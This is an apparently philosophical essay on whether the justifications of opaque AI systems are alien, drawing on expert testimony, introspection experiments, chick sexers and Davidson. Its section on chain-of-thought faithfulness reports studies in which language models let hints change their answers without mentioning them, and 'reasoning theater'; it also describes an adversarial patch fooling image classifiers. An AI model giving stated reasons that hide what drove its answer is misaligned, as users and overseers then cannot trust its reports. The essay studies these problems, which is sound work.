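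The comparison with scientists' minds is harder to answer. In her original article, Koskinen replies that a scientific claim rests on public data and arguments, not on whatever went on in the scientist's head. That support need not resemble the way the scientist first had the idea. An AI system's output may have no such independent support. She sees no problem when researchers use the system to suggest a hypothesis and then test it by other means, because the testing provides that support.

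Peters discusses this in a second article, *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), using the example of a neuroradiologist who thinks that a patient has Alzheimer's disease. The neuroradiologist points out amyloid plaques (clumps of protein associated with the disease) on the brain scan, and says that she trained on thousands of such scans and that her previous classifications have been highly accurate. These are strong reasons to believe her, though they don't reveal everything that happened in her mind. Software can similarly highlight the parts of a scan that most affected a network's output, and developers can report the network's training and accuracy. They can also test the highlighting by masking those parts of the scan. If the network does just as well without them, they probably weren't important.

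The two cases are alike in training and accuracy. But pointing to plaques supports the diagnosis only because doctors already know, from other evidence, that plaques are associated with Alzheimer's. A highlighted patch shows where a change to the image would change the output. It doesn't show what about the patch matters, or how that relates to the disease. If a doctor sees plaques in the patch, the doctor can supply that explanation. If the doctor sees nothing unusual, the highlighting adds little reason to trust the output beyond the network's past accuracy. Peters therefore makes a good case that developers can answer for a network as a whole, but not that anyone can always answer for a particular output.

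### Deference to experts as a model

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, asks when it is ethical to accept opaque AI, and uses Hardwig's layperson as a guide. Patients can trust doctors without understanding medical reasoning because licensing boards and other institutions check doctors' competence and can take away their licences. Ross thinks people want AI to be transparent mainly because they want it to be trustworthy. If institutions could establish trustworthiness another way, people could sometimes do without transparency.

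Ross adapts Hardwig's conditions to AI. On Ross's account, people may defer to an opaque model when the consequences are serious only if neither humans nor transparent models have done the task on the same scale, no transparent model practically could, and nobody can explain the opaque model well enough in the time available. The benefits must also outweigh both the harm from failure and the harm from not doing the task at all. Ross accepts that these conditions would rule out many current uses of opaque AI.

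It is less clear what would replace the institutions that certify experts. One of Ross's suggestions is to build several models with different designs and different training data, and see whether they agree, since laypeople take agreement among independent experts as a sign that the experts are right. How much the agreement is worth depends on how independent the models are. Suppose that three models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, then:

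chance that all three are right = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

chance that all three are wrong = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

chance that they are wrong, given that they agree = 0.001 / (0.729 + 0.001) ≈ 0.14%

But if the models always make the same mistakes, they always agree and are still wrong 10% of the time. Human experts can share mistakes too, because they share teachers and textbooks. However, people can ask them for their reasons and may discover that they all relied on the same bad study. With opaque models, people have to look for clues in the training data and the pattern of errors.

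Experts have also built up a record over many years, which AI models have not. Ross speculates that epochs, or complete passes through the training data, might stand in for the passage of time. This doesn't seem right, because repeating the same data adds no new cases, just as rereading a textbook doesn't give a medical student experience with more patients.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, defends Ross's general method. Most philosophers think giving testimony requires an intention to communicate, and Bell presumes that current AI systems have no intentions. But people can still reason about a system as if it were a human testifier, much as scientists use models that differ from the things they represent. The comparison only has to hold in the respects that matter to the argument. Ross's argument depends on whether outside checks can establish reliability, so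 it doesn't matter that a network has no intentions.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) takes a less favourable view of the comparison. It contrasts trust in clinicians, which rests on their training, experience and knowledge, with trust in machines, which people adjust as they use them. If a washing machine predicts how long a wash will take, its owner can check the prediction against a clock. But a patient can't learn from repeated use whether to believe a diagnosis of their own tumour. Someone else has to have recorded how often such diagnoses were right across many patients, so the patient still needs the kind of institutions Ross describes.

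### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on deep networks, but argues that their grounds for doing so are of a new kind. On this view, the grounds don't reduce to a record of success or to the grounds for trusting instruments or experts.

The track record of deep learning in general is no help, since nobody has counted all the failed attempts to train a network. One network's record on test data is better evidence, but networks that do equally well in tests can behave very differently in use. There may also be so many kinds of rare case that even a large test set misses most of them.

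Some instruments work by a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation passing through the gas sets off a cascade of electrons, which the counter registers. Scientists can rely on instruments like this without understanding them. Galileo kept improving his telescopes when nobody could properly explain how lenses bend light. Other instruments, such as simulations, carry out a procedure that scientists have theoretical reasons to trust. Duede thinks a deep network fits neither description, because no physical process like the one in a Geiger counter connects its output to the world, and nobody knows which general principles its learned procedure follows.

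Scientists can test a network without a theory of its weights, as Galileo could test a telescope without a theory of lenses, but the results generalise less far. A mercury thermometer that is right at 10 degrees and at 30 will be right at 20, because mercury expands smoothly. A network, however, can label two pictures correctly and mislabel a third that a person would find very similar. Koskinen describes a case from 2018, in which Tom Brown and his colleagues designed a small, colourful patch to print and place in a scene. Image classifiers then labelled the whole picture a toaster, whatever else was in it. Ordinary test pictures would not have revealed this weakness.

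Duede's argument about experts uses Hardwig's condition that a chain of trust must end in reasons somebody can examine. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician has proved it and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. This is reasonable because somebody can examine the proof. Duede is willing to suppose that networks also have reasons for their outputs, but if nobody can examine those reasons, nobody can tell whether they are any good. Software that highlights influential inputs doesn't solve this, because it only estimates how the output would change if the input did. People then have to guess at the network's reasons, whereas a mathematician can find out why a theorem is true by reading its proof.

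This argument works better for mathematicians than for experts who cannot fully state their reasons. It also assumes that the chain has to end inside the network, though, as Ortmann suggests, it could end with the people who tested the network. Duede would reply that test results are not enough on their own. Sam Baron has claimed that people can appropriately trust AI they cannot explain if they have good evidence from past cases. Fan has replied that opacity rules such trust out, but Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

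Of these positions, Duede's is the closest to Weinberger's, because Duede holds that the grounds for believing a network are new in kind. But they aren't alien in kind, since Duede expects them to come from observing networks and experimenting on them, and people can follow such experiments even when they can't follow the network itself.

### A tumour on a scan

Suppose a radiologist tells a patient that a scan shows a tumour. Now suppose the same finding comes from a network that sorts scans into "tumour" and "no tumour" and gives no written reasons. The patient, or another doctor, might want to ask further questions.

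| Question | What the radiologist can offer | What the network can offer |
|---|---|---|
| What on the scan shows this? | Points to a mass and describes its shape and edges | With extra software, a map of the areas that most affected the output |
| Why does that suggest a tumour? | Explains how tumours grow and what earlier cases looked like | Nothing, though a doctor may recognise something in the highlighted area |
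| What else could it be? | Names a cyst or a scar and says what counts against each | Nothing beyond its two labels |
| How often are such findings right? | Often only a rough estimate | Exact figures from tests, if the test scans were like this one |
| Would a second look give the same answer? | Usually, but not always | Yes, if the scan and the program are unchanged |
| What would change the answer? | Names a further test or a finding that would count against a tumour | People can alter the image, run the network again and see |
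| Who answers for a mistake? | The radiologist, who could lose their licence | The hospital or the manufacturer, who may be unable to explain the mistake |

The network is more accurate and consistent than the radiologist, who is better at explaining what the finding means. But the patient can't check most of what the radiologist says. As Hardwig observed, a layperson may be unable to tell a good medical reason from a bad one, so an explanation of how tumours grow could be convincing and wrong. The reasons are more useful to another doctor, who can look at the same mass and object that its edge seems irregular only because the patient moved. A doctor who disagrees with the network can challenge its label or how people tested it, but has no reasoning to correct.

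A hospital might use both a network and a radiologist. If the network flags a scan and the radiologist then sees a tumour in the highlighted area, the patient can believe it on the radiologist's grounds, and the network has only helped to find it. The case is harder when the network flags a scan and the radiologist sees nothing wrong. A radiologist who passes the result on is then a layperson too, relying on whoever tested the network. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that using opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high, and their worry seems most justified here. The testers may know how often the network is right about such scans, but nobody knows which features of this scan led the network to flag it. If the doctors take a biopsy, a pathologist can examine the tissue, and the chain of trust will again end with someone who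 has evidence about this patient.

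## Stated reasons and actual processes in people and in models

A radiologist who points to a mass on a scan gives a reason for the diagnosis, and a bare label from a network comes with none. This counts in the radiologist's favour partly because people assume that the reason had something to do with how she reached the diagnosis. But psychologists have found many cases in which people's explanations of themselves are wrong. Those findings support the parity objection to Weinberger's claim:

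1. Nobody can follow the processes in a person's brain that lead to a belief.
2. The reasons people state are often a poor guide to those processes.
3. People's beliefs can be justified all the same, and nobody calls their justification alien.
4. So a network's justification isn't alien merely because nobody can follow its calculation.

Weinberger more or less grants the first step when he says that a diagram of a Go player's neural states would not explain the player's move. The second step depends on experiments.

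### What people get wrong about their own choices

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published a series of small studies of how well people can report what influenced them. In one, they asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone said no.

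In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Those who had learned that pair were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, memorising the pair raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when asked to explain their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

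People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect on them. The researchers gave 152 students an extract from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact.

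Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who explain their own behaviour are mostly judging what would plausibly cause such behaviour, rather than observing its causes. As evidence, they pointed out that people who only read a description of an experiment made much the same guesses as the participants.

The researchers deliberately picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so the studies don't show how often people are wrong in general. There is also a dispute about what the shoppers were wrong about. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection confuse the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process. For example, a shopper might know that she compared the pairs and thought the last one was the finest, without knowing that its position made it seem so. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the parity objection, because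 she still doesn't know what caused her preference.

In a later experiment, individual people gave reasons for choices they had not made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch immediately in only 13% of the 354 such trials. Including everyone who later said they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26%. People were no better at noticing the switch when the two faces looked very different.

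Those who missed the switch explained their "choice" as confidently and in as much detail as they explained their real choices. Some of their reasons mentioned features that only the rejected face had, so those reasons cannot have produced the original choice. A few people instead described the face they had originally chosen, praising a smile that the woman in the photograph in front of them did not have. Johansson and colleagues note that, on a radical reading, the invented explanations were so similar to the explanations of real choices that they cast doubt on those too.

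However, these experiments are about preferences, and there is no good reason to prefer one of several identical stockings. A much older experiment, by Norman Maier in 1931, is closer to the case of knowledge. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. One solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked past, and they typically had the idea within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them mentioned the hint, even after persistent questions.

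Most of Maier's subjects couldn't say where their idea came from, but they knew why it would work. A weighted cord swings, so a person holding the other cord can catch it. That is a good reason whatever prompted the idea. The experiments therefore show that people are often wrong about the causes of what they think, but not that they lack good reasons for it. The parity objection requires a case in which the only reason people can offer is that they are usually right.

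### Experts who cannot say how they sort chicks

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males within a day of hatching, when the only visible difference is in a bump about the size of a pinhead. Professional chick sexers look at each bird for about half a second, sort around 1,000 an hour and get more than 98% right. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that, in many cases, they say they have no idea how they decide. One sexer said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Philosophers have taken an interest in chick sexers because the sexers seem to have knowledge that they cannot justify.

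Horsey thinks their skill is unusual only in being hard to learn, since few people could say how they recognise a chair or a tiger either. He argues, mainly from evidence about reading, that such judgements use particular cues even when people feel they are seeing the whole thing at once. Practised readers feel they recognise whole words at a glance. But when experimenters asked whether a word named a flower, people often said yes to "rows", which suggests that they were turning letters into sounds without noticing.

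Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, found a visual cue that helps distinguish male chicks from females. They interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sorted 55 million birds over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each of 18 photographs. The circled bump bulged outwards in males but was flat or hollow in females. People who knew nothing about chicks classified 60.5% of the photographs correctly at first, and 84% after reading for about a minute about where to look and what shape to look for. Others who took the test twice without instructions got slightly worse.

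Five professionals scored only 72% on the same photographs, but the comparison is unfair to them because most of the photographs showed rare and difficult types, and professionals are used to handling live birds. The change in the beginners' mistakes is more informative. Before the instructions, beginners and professionals mostly found different photographs hard (a correlation of 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, which is good evidence that the professionals were relying largely on the same cue.

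The chick sexers only partly support the parity objection. They show that people can have a reliable skill they can't explain, and that others will accept their judgements without reasons. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers one cent for each bird they got right and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. For 1,000 birds, a sexer with 99% accuracy would earn $9.90 − $3.50 = $6.40, while one with 97% accuracy would owe the hatchery 80 cents. But the sexers turned out to be using a distinction that could be described on a sheet of paper and that anyone could learn in a minute, and nobody can assume that the same is true of a network.

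### Whether machines face a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) used evidence of this kind to argue that people ask too much of machines in official decisions, such as whether to grant bail. Judges give reasons for these decisions, but the reasons may not be what moved them. A judge who has decided on a fair outcome but has no precedent for it may search past cases until something fits. Research also suggests that hostile publicity about a defendant sways judges about as much as it sways jurors. Zerilli and colleagues argue that if people accept stated reasons from a judge whose brain is "largely a black box", they should not insist on seeing the inner workings of an algorithm.

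They should ask instead for the sort of explanation that people give one another. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, her friends want to hear that she is saving for a house, and a list of her brain states would be no use to them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour, by beliefs and desires, the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues think that software can already supply something similar. For example, an insurer's program could show a driver that he would have got the cheapest rate if he had done no more than 10% of his driving at night.

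In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the double standard argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, people are wrong to worry that it should be more transparent. Both are open to challenge. Zerilli and colleagues themselves allow that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people.

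In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue for a double standard. One reason comes from the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. The plane's software received a false reading from a faulty sensor and pushed the nose down. The engineers most needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor. We could explain the crash in the way Dennett describes, by saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high, but that would leave out the flaw in the design. People can also inspect and change the design of software far more easily than they can rewire a brain, and they are responsible for that design, so it is reasonable to ask more of software than of people.

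This is a good argument about safety, but it does nothing to show that machine justification is alien. If anything, it suggests that machines are easier to study than people are. The second argument is closer to Weinberger's. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a network that recognises pictures of dogs. It takes in 1,200 numbers describing the colours of pixels and combines them into new quantities, one of which might be

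(x₁⁷ × x₄ × ∛x₅) / x₂³

where each x is the value for one pixel. Suppose this quantity does a lot to determine whether the network labels a picture as a dog. No ordinary belief, such as that dogs have four legs, corresponds to it. They call such a network a proper black box, and conclude that nobody can explain its outputs by beliefs and reasons, even when it is working well.

Individual neurons in a person's brain don't correspond to ordinary beliefs any more than the units of an artificial network do. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept, for the sake of argument, Dennett's view that we are entitled to talk about someone's beliefs because doing so lets us predict what they will do. But they argue that such predictions fail with a proper black box. Changing one pixel to blue might alter the label on one picture and make no difference to the next, so saying that the network "believes" blue matters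 there wouldn't help us predict its labels.

So whether they are right depends on the network. We can predict that a good classifier will label most pictures of dogs correctly, but if we explain its labels in terms of legs and fur, a strange picture may soon prove the explanation wrong. With a language model, people can predict much more by treating it as if it had beliefs, and it can also produce reasons on request. The next question is whether those reasons are any better than the shoppers'.

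### How a language model added 36 and 59

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic traced what happened inside one of its Claude models as it added 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Suppose the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97. The second adds 6 and 9 and gets a last digit of 5. The ten whole numbers from 88 to 97 each have a different last digit, so the answer must be 95.

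When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This was not what had happened inside the model. The reply looks a lot like Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people gave the sort of explanation that usually fits. The model had learned from a great deal of text in which people explain sums by carrying, and none of that text could have described the two paths inside the model.

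But the explanation is also a valid proof that 36 + 59 = 95. Anyone who checks its steps has an ordinary human justification for the answer, just as Maier's subjects had a good reason to expect the pendulum to work. Once researchers had found the real process, people could understand that too. It combines an estimate of the sum with its last digit, and together they give a reason for the answer that a child could follow.

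A mismatch between a model's stated reasons and its actual process is more worrying when readers can't check the reasons. If a model recommends a drug and lists three reasons for it, a patient may assume that the recommendation came from weighing them. If it came from something else, such as a brand name in the patient's question, the list is misleading even if every item is true.

### Hints that models use but do not mention

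Researchers can test for this with hints. They usually study reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long stretch of working before they answer. They ask a multiple-choice question once on its own and once with a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. They then look only at the questions where the hint changed the model's answer to C, and check whether the working mentions the hint. If hints change a model's answer to 40 questions and its working mentions the hint for 10 of them, the model scores 25%.

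Anthropic ran such tests in 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model. Both models often left out hints that had changed their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that they mentioned these hints as little as 25% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (2026) compares models' working with the answers that they go on to give the user. Among the open-weight models it tested (models that anyone can download), 87.5% of the stretches of working mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. Three models had even wider gaps:

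| Model | Working that mentions the hint | Answers that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave differently. The figures also can't show whether models have improved since Anthropic's tests, because the models, hints and counting methods differed.

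In these failures, the model's own working contained the relevant fact, but its answer left it out. A shopper who denied that position mattered had no accurate account of her choice to give, so the closer human comparison is a judge who reaches a decision on one ground and justifies it in writing on another. The comparison is limited, because a judge may intend to hide something and the counts are not evidence that a model does.

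The counts are also rough. The comparison between models' working and their answers relied on a keyword search, and *Lie to Me* warns that such figures show the direction of the gap better than its exact size. The paper's two more careful methods for grading whether models acknowledged hints gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. They differed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints that appealed to someone's opinion. This weakens another of the paper's findings, that models are less open about hints involving social pressure than about hints involving rule-breaking.

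A deeper problem is that mentioning a hint is different from relying on it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model's working may mention the hint only in a final check, after reasoning that the hint did not influence. The paper also argues that working can be faithful to the process behind the answer without mentioning the hint. Perhaps the hint made the model's output favour C, and the working then gave the considerations that really did lead from there to C. Such an account would be incomplete, but so are all people's accounts of their reasons. A doctor who explains a diagnosis doesn't mention the textbook that first made her think of the disease.

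*Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes 2026 work in which researchers used models' internal states to detect when an answer was already settled. They found that models sometimes settle on an answer early and then keep producing reasoning, which they called "reasoning theater". The later steps cannot be how the model reached its answer, although they may still be good reasons to believe it.

The keyword counts offer a little evidence about whether people can read the working. Software could find the hint by searching for ordinary words in about nine out of ten stretches of working, so at least that part was in plain language, though a person might not be able to follow the rest.

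The evidence about models suggests that their stated reasons are about as accurate as people's. Both people and models sometimes give explanations that don't match what produced their answers. The evidence doesn't suggest that models' reasons are alien, since carrying the one and deferring to a professor are both familiar. But it does mean that nobody can assume a model's stated reasons describe how it calculated its answer.

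### Answering for reasons

One reply to the parity objection is that all of this evidence is correct but concerns the wrong thing. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued in 1956 that to call a state knowledge is to place it in what he called the space of reasons, the practice of "justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than to describe what is happening inside someone. For example, a woman who says that a tie is green takes on a commitment. She can't then say that it is blue all over, and if a friend points out that the shop has tinted lights, she has to check the tie outside or withdraw the claim.

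On this account, the processes in her brain were never her justification, so it doesn't matter that nobody can follow them. The parity objection compares her neurons with a network's weights, when it should compare the reasons she can give for her claim with any the network can provide. A classifier that outputs only "tumour" cannot provide any, so its calculation would not be a justification, alien or otherwise.

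Professional chick sexers meet Sellars's standard for reporting observations, even though they can't say what they saw. He thought that people who report what they observe must also know that their reports are reliable in the circumstances. A professional sexer knows this from her record. Even if she can't describe the bump, she can defend her judgement by saying that she has sorted a million birds a year and that the hatchery has kept count of her mistakes.

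As with the scan, a network's testers can cite its record, but then they are the ones answering for the network. Thalmann (2026) similarly argues in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?* that learning from data does not make a network a participant in a living practice whose members answer to one another, so the network is best seen as an instrument. The competence, on this view, belongs mainly to the people and institutions that train, test and correct it. On similar grounds, *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) advises against systems that make decisions and leave people only to check the outputs. But it argues that people can use opaque systems in other roles, even when the stakes are high, and still explain what they decided.

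Sellars's argument works well against classifiers, but less clearly against language models, which can cite evidence, reply to objections and withdraw claims. Its defenders need to say what is missing when a model does these things.

### Whether models live up to the reasons they give

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) agrees that people often get the causes of their decisions wrong, but argues that they then tend to make their explanations come true. For example, a recruiter might say that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience when in fact she disliked his photograph. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. Because people learn from childhood to expect this kind of criticism, she will probably start to give experience more weight, which makes her explanation a better guide to her future decisions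 even though it was false about the original one.

Later studies of choice blindness support this. When people saw the same faces again, those who had missed the switch tended to choose the face they had originally rejected and then defended. In another study, researchers misled people about how they had rated a political statement. Many accepted the opposite view as their own, and the change could last a week, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

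Peters contrasts this with software that explains a network's decisions from outside. Suppose a network relies on ethnicity to predict which prisoners will reoffend. Age is correlated with ethnicity in the records, so the explaining program reports that age was the main factor. Nothing then makes the network start using age, so the explanation stays false until a person corrects it.

The evidence that people do better is mostly indirect. Peters infers it partly from how rarely people accuse one another of inconsistency, and acknowledges knowing of no study comparing how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. Peters also argues that an expert's unconscious habits are often more trustworthy than a network's because the expert first learned them as explicit rules with reasons. That may be true of doctors, but it doesn't fit the chick sexers well. None of the five professionals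 remembered seeing simple diagrams of the difference between male and female chicks during training. They learned by sorting live birds while experts corrected their mistakes, which is much closer to how a network learns.

Language models also fit the contrast badly, because the same network states the reasons and gives the next answer. Each word it writes becomes part of the input for the words that follow. Suppose a model assessing loan applications for a bank rejects one applicant and explains that he has been in his job for only three months. If a second applicant in the same conversation has also been in his job for three months, the earlier explanation is part of the input and can make another rejection more likely. The program that explained the prison predictions had no feedback of this kind.

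Experiments are needed to show whether the feedback is strong enough. The hint tests don't show this, because they compare a single answer with the reasons given for it. A better test would follow what the model does next. Researchers could find a case where changing the applicant's postcode reverses the decision, although the model's explanation mentions only his job. They could then present new applicants, some with the same postcode and a long record of employment, others with a different postcode and a new job. If the decisions still followed the postcode, the stated reason would have had no influence on them.

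Models that revise their answers when challenged need a similar test. In Sellars's practice, a speaker should give way to a good objection and hold firm against a bad one, though people do not always manage this. The hint tests show that a model's answer can change just because somebody expressed an opinion, so backing down is weak evidence that a model is responding to reasons. To find out whether it is, researchers would have to challenge both correct and wrong answers with arguments of varying quality.

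People and models also differ in how long their commitments last. The people in the political study kept their new opinions for a week. A language model starts each conversation without the text of earlier ones unless its developers have set it up to keep notes, and many copies may be running at once, so a reason stated to one applicant need not affect the decision about another. Even within a conversation, the text is the model's only record of what it said. If someone replaced its answer with a different one, as the experimenters swapped the photographs, the model would have no separate memory of the original. Developers can reduce these problems by saving notes and sharing them between copies, which suggests that the difference comes from how people have built the systems so far.

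The recruiter also keeps to her reasons because she minds what her colleagues think of her, which is probably not true of a model. Zerilli and colleagues would say that this doesn't matter, because machines have no selfish motives for penalties to counteract, but a decision can go wrong without a selfish motive, as it does when a stray hint changes an answer. On Sellars's view, it is more important that someone be answerable when a stated reason turns out to be bad. At present the bank is answerable, and it can promise to apply the same rule to every applicant and check whether the model does.

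Current language models meet part of Peters's condition. Their stated reasons can shape what they do next, but there is little evidence of how reliably this happens, and the effect may not outlast the conversation. Meeting the condition in full would only make a model more predictable. Participants in the choice-blindness study became consistent by sticking to a choice they had never made. Similarly, a model that rejected every loan applicant with a new job would be consistent whether or not such applicants repay their loans.

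## Whether a network could use concepts that humans lack

The reasons a language model gives are in ordinary words, but the calculations that produce those words may use distinctions that people have never drawn. Concepts that can't be translated into human terms would best support the strong reading of Weinberger's claim, because people might not be able to grasp them even with more time or memory.

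### What people mean by "alien"

People who call AI alien often mean something weaker than that it uses concepts humans lack. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) distinguish four uses of the word in *Xeno-Interpretability*. One describes a system's abilities. They say that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, mainly uses the word this way in *An Alien Mind*, to describe systems that came about very differently from biological minds and that surpass people at some tasks but not at others.

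A system might also have alien goals, such as covering the Moon in bicycles. People could usually understand and describe such goals even if they didn't share them. Other researchers use "alien" for scientific ideas that make sense but that no existing group of scientists was likely to think of. Once somebody writes such an idea down, other scientists can understand and test it.

Pierucci and colleagues suggest a stronger possibility, that a language model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. Strange abilities, goals and ideas are compatible with a justification that people can follow. For example, AlphaGo's strength at Go doesn't show that it uses untranslatable concepts, since it might apply familiar ones better than people do.

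### Outputs with no human equivalent

Even when a network's output looks familiar, it can be unclear what gives that output its meaning. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a woman called Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a network has given her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes that number a measure of her creditworthiness. The bank can show her about 150,000 connections between neurons, but nothing about those connections shows that the score concerns credit. It can also tell her that programmers trained the network to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With different training data, the same program might have assessed people's politics instead. So the meaning of "550" seems to depend on the network's history and use as well as its arithmetic.

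The same facts might give an output a meaning that no human sentence has. A later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever 2024), describes a hypothetical community where people are dying younger than they used to and nobody knows why. Researchers feed a network medical records, weather data, crime reports, social media posts and traffic records. The network identifies a crucial factor and marks some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure as instances of it. The factor might be a known disease, or a new one that only needs a name. But it might cut across categories such as disease and violence, so that no human word or phrase picks out the same things.

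People would at least know what kind of concept they were missing. The network sorts things into those that have the factor and those that don't, so its output works like an adjective that nobody understands. A network that makes maps could be much stranger. If its designers let it improve its own methods, it might adopt an unfamiliar geometry, combine distances with dates and political ties, and make each symbol's meaning depend on all the others. Eventually people might not recognise its output as a map.

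Cappelen and Dever add that ordinary words may not have their ordinary meaning when a network produces them. If a language model outputs "Lucie is high risk", we need an argument that this means what it would mean if a banker said it. For a credit-scoring network, that argument is fairly easy to make, since the bank built the network to do the assessors' job.

Both examples are imaginary, and they show at most that alien content is possible. They also assume the hardest part, which is that no compound of human concepts could express what the network found. Cappelen and Dever stipulate this for the network that studied lifespans, but that network might only have found a long combination of ordinary conditions, like Weinberger's imagined pattern of veins, which such a compound could express.

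### Bridging and integration

If translation fails, people might still learn something from the network. One approach, which Cappelen and Dever call *bridging*, is to find a human concept that corresponds to the network's concept without matching it exactly. The nearest concept may be good enough, or a partial match may help, as a description of a painting captures some of what the painting shows.

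Bridging can work even between very different kinds of content. On one view of language, "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, so it can't be true or false, and it isn't a translation of the statement "I am in pain." But a listener who treats "ouch" as a report of pain will understand the speaker well enough for most purposes.

The other approach is *integration*, in which people acquire the network's concept. The easy way is to invent a word, say "gloobish", and define it as "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes", but this achieves very little. Similarly, someone who knows no Greek could define "iliadic" as whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean and learn nothing about the poem.

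It would be better if "gloobish" meant the feature itself. Many people use "elm" to talk about elms even though they couldn't tell one from a beech, because they defer to botanists about which trees are elms. Cappelen and Dever aren't sure people can defer to a machine this way, since deferring to someone may involve respecting them as a person who knows the subject. Even if people can, using the word wouldn't bring them any closer to seeing why gloobish things shorten lives.

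Learning from examples looks more promising. A network could correct people's attempts to pick out gloobish things, as experts did with the trainee chick sexers. If people learned to do this well, "gloobish" would express a human concept, though they might not be able to explain it. A justification that used the concept would be hard to put into words but not alien in kind.

### Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

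Some philosophers doubt that a completely alien set of concepts is possible. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argued against the idea that thinkers might organise the world by entirely different systems of concepts, or conceptual schemes. He assumed that people share a scheme if they can translate one another's languages. A completely alien scheme would then belong to a language that nobody could translate into ours, and Davidson asked what could show that it was a language at all.

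His answer depends on how people interpret speech. Suppose a two-masted boat called a ketch sails past, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken it for a yawl, a similar boat with its rear mast in a different position. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" for ketches. You have to assume something about his beliefs to decide what he means, because you usually can't find out what he believes without already understanding his words.

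Davidson thinks an interpreter has to start by assuming that a speaker is right about most things, and then match the speaker's sentences with the situations that would make them true. He calls this charity, and says that anyone who wants to understand others must use it. An interpreter who succeeds will therefore agree with the speaker about a great deal. If the interpretation fails completely, the interpreter has no grounds for saying that the speaker believes anything, and so none for calling the noises speech.

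Davidson says that we don't understand truth in another language apart from translation. The German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and anyone who says so has already translated it. If he is right, we can't make sense of the idea that an alien's sentences could be mostly true even if nobody could translate them.

Davidson also considers a chain of languages. Perhaps we could translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. We would have to take their word for it, and then we would start to wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly.

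Cappelen and Dever reply that we might recognise an activity as intelligent and still be unable to translate it. For example, an alien guided by beliefs and desires might clearly be sorting objects, but into groups that match none of our categories. They also argue that Davidson's method may not apply to AI, because interpreters have to start from a speaker's beliefs, desires or actions, and a network may have none of these, or only something loosely like them.

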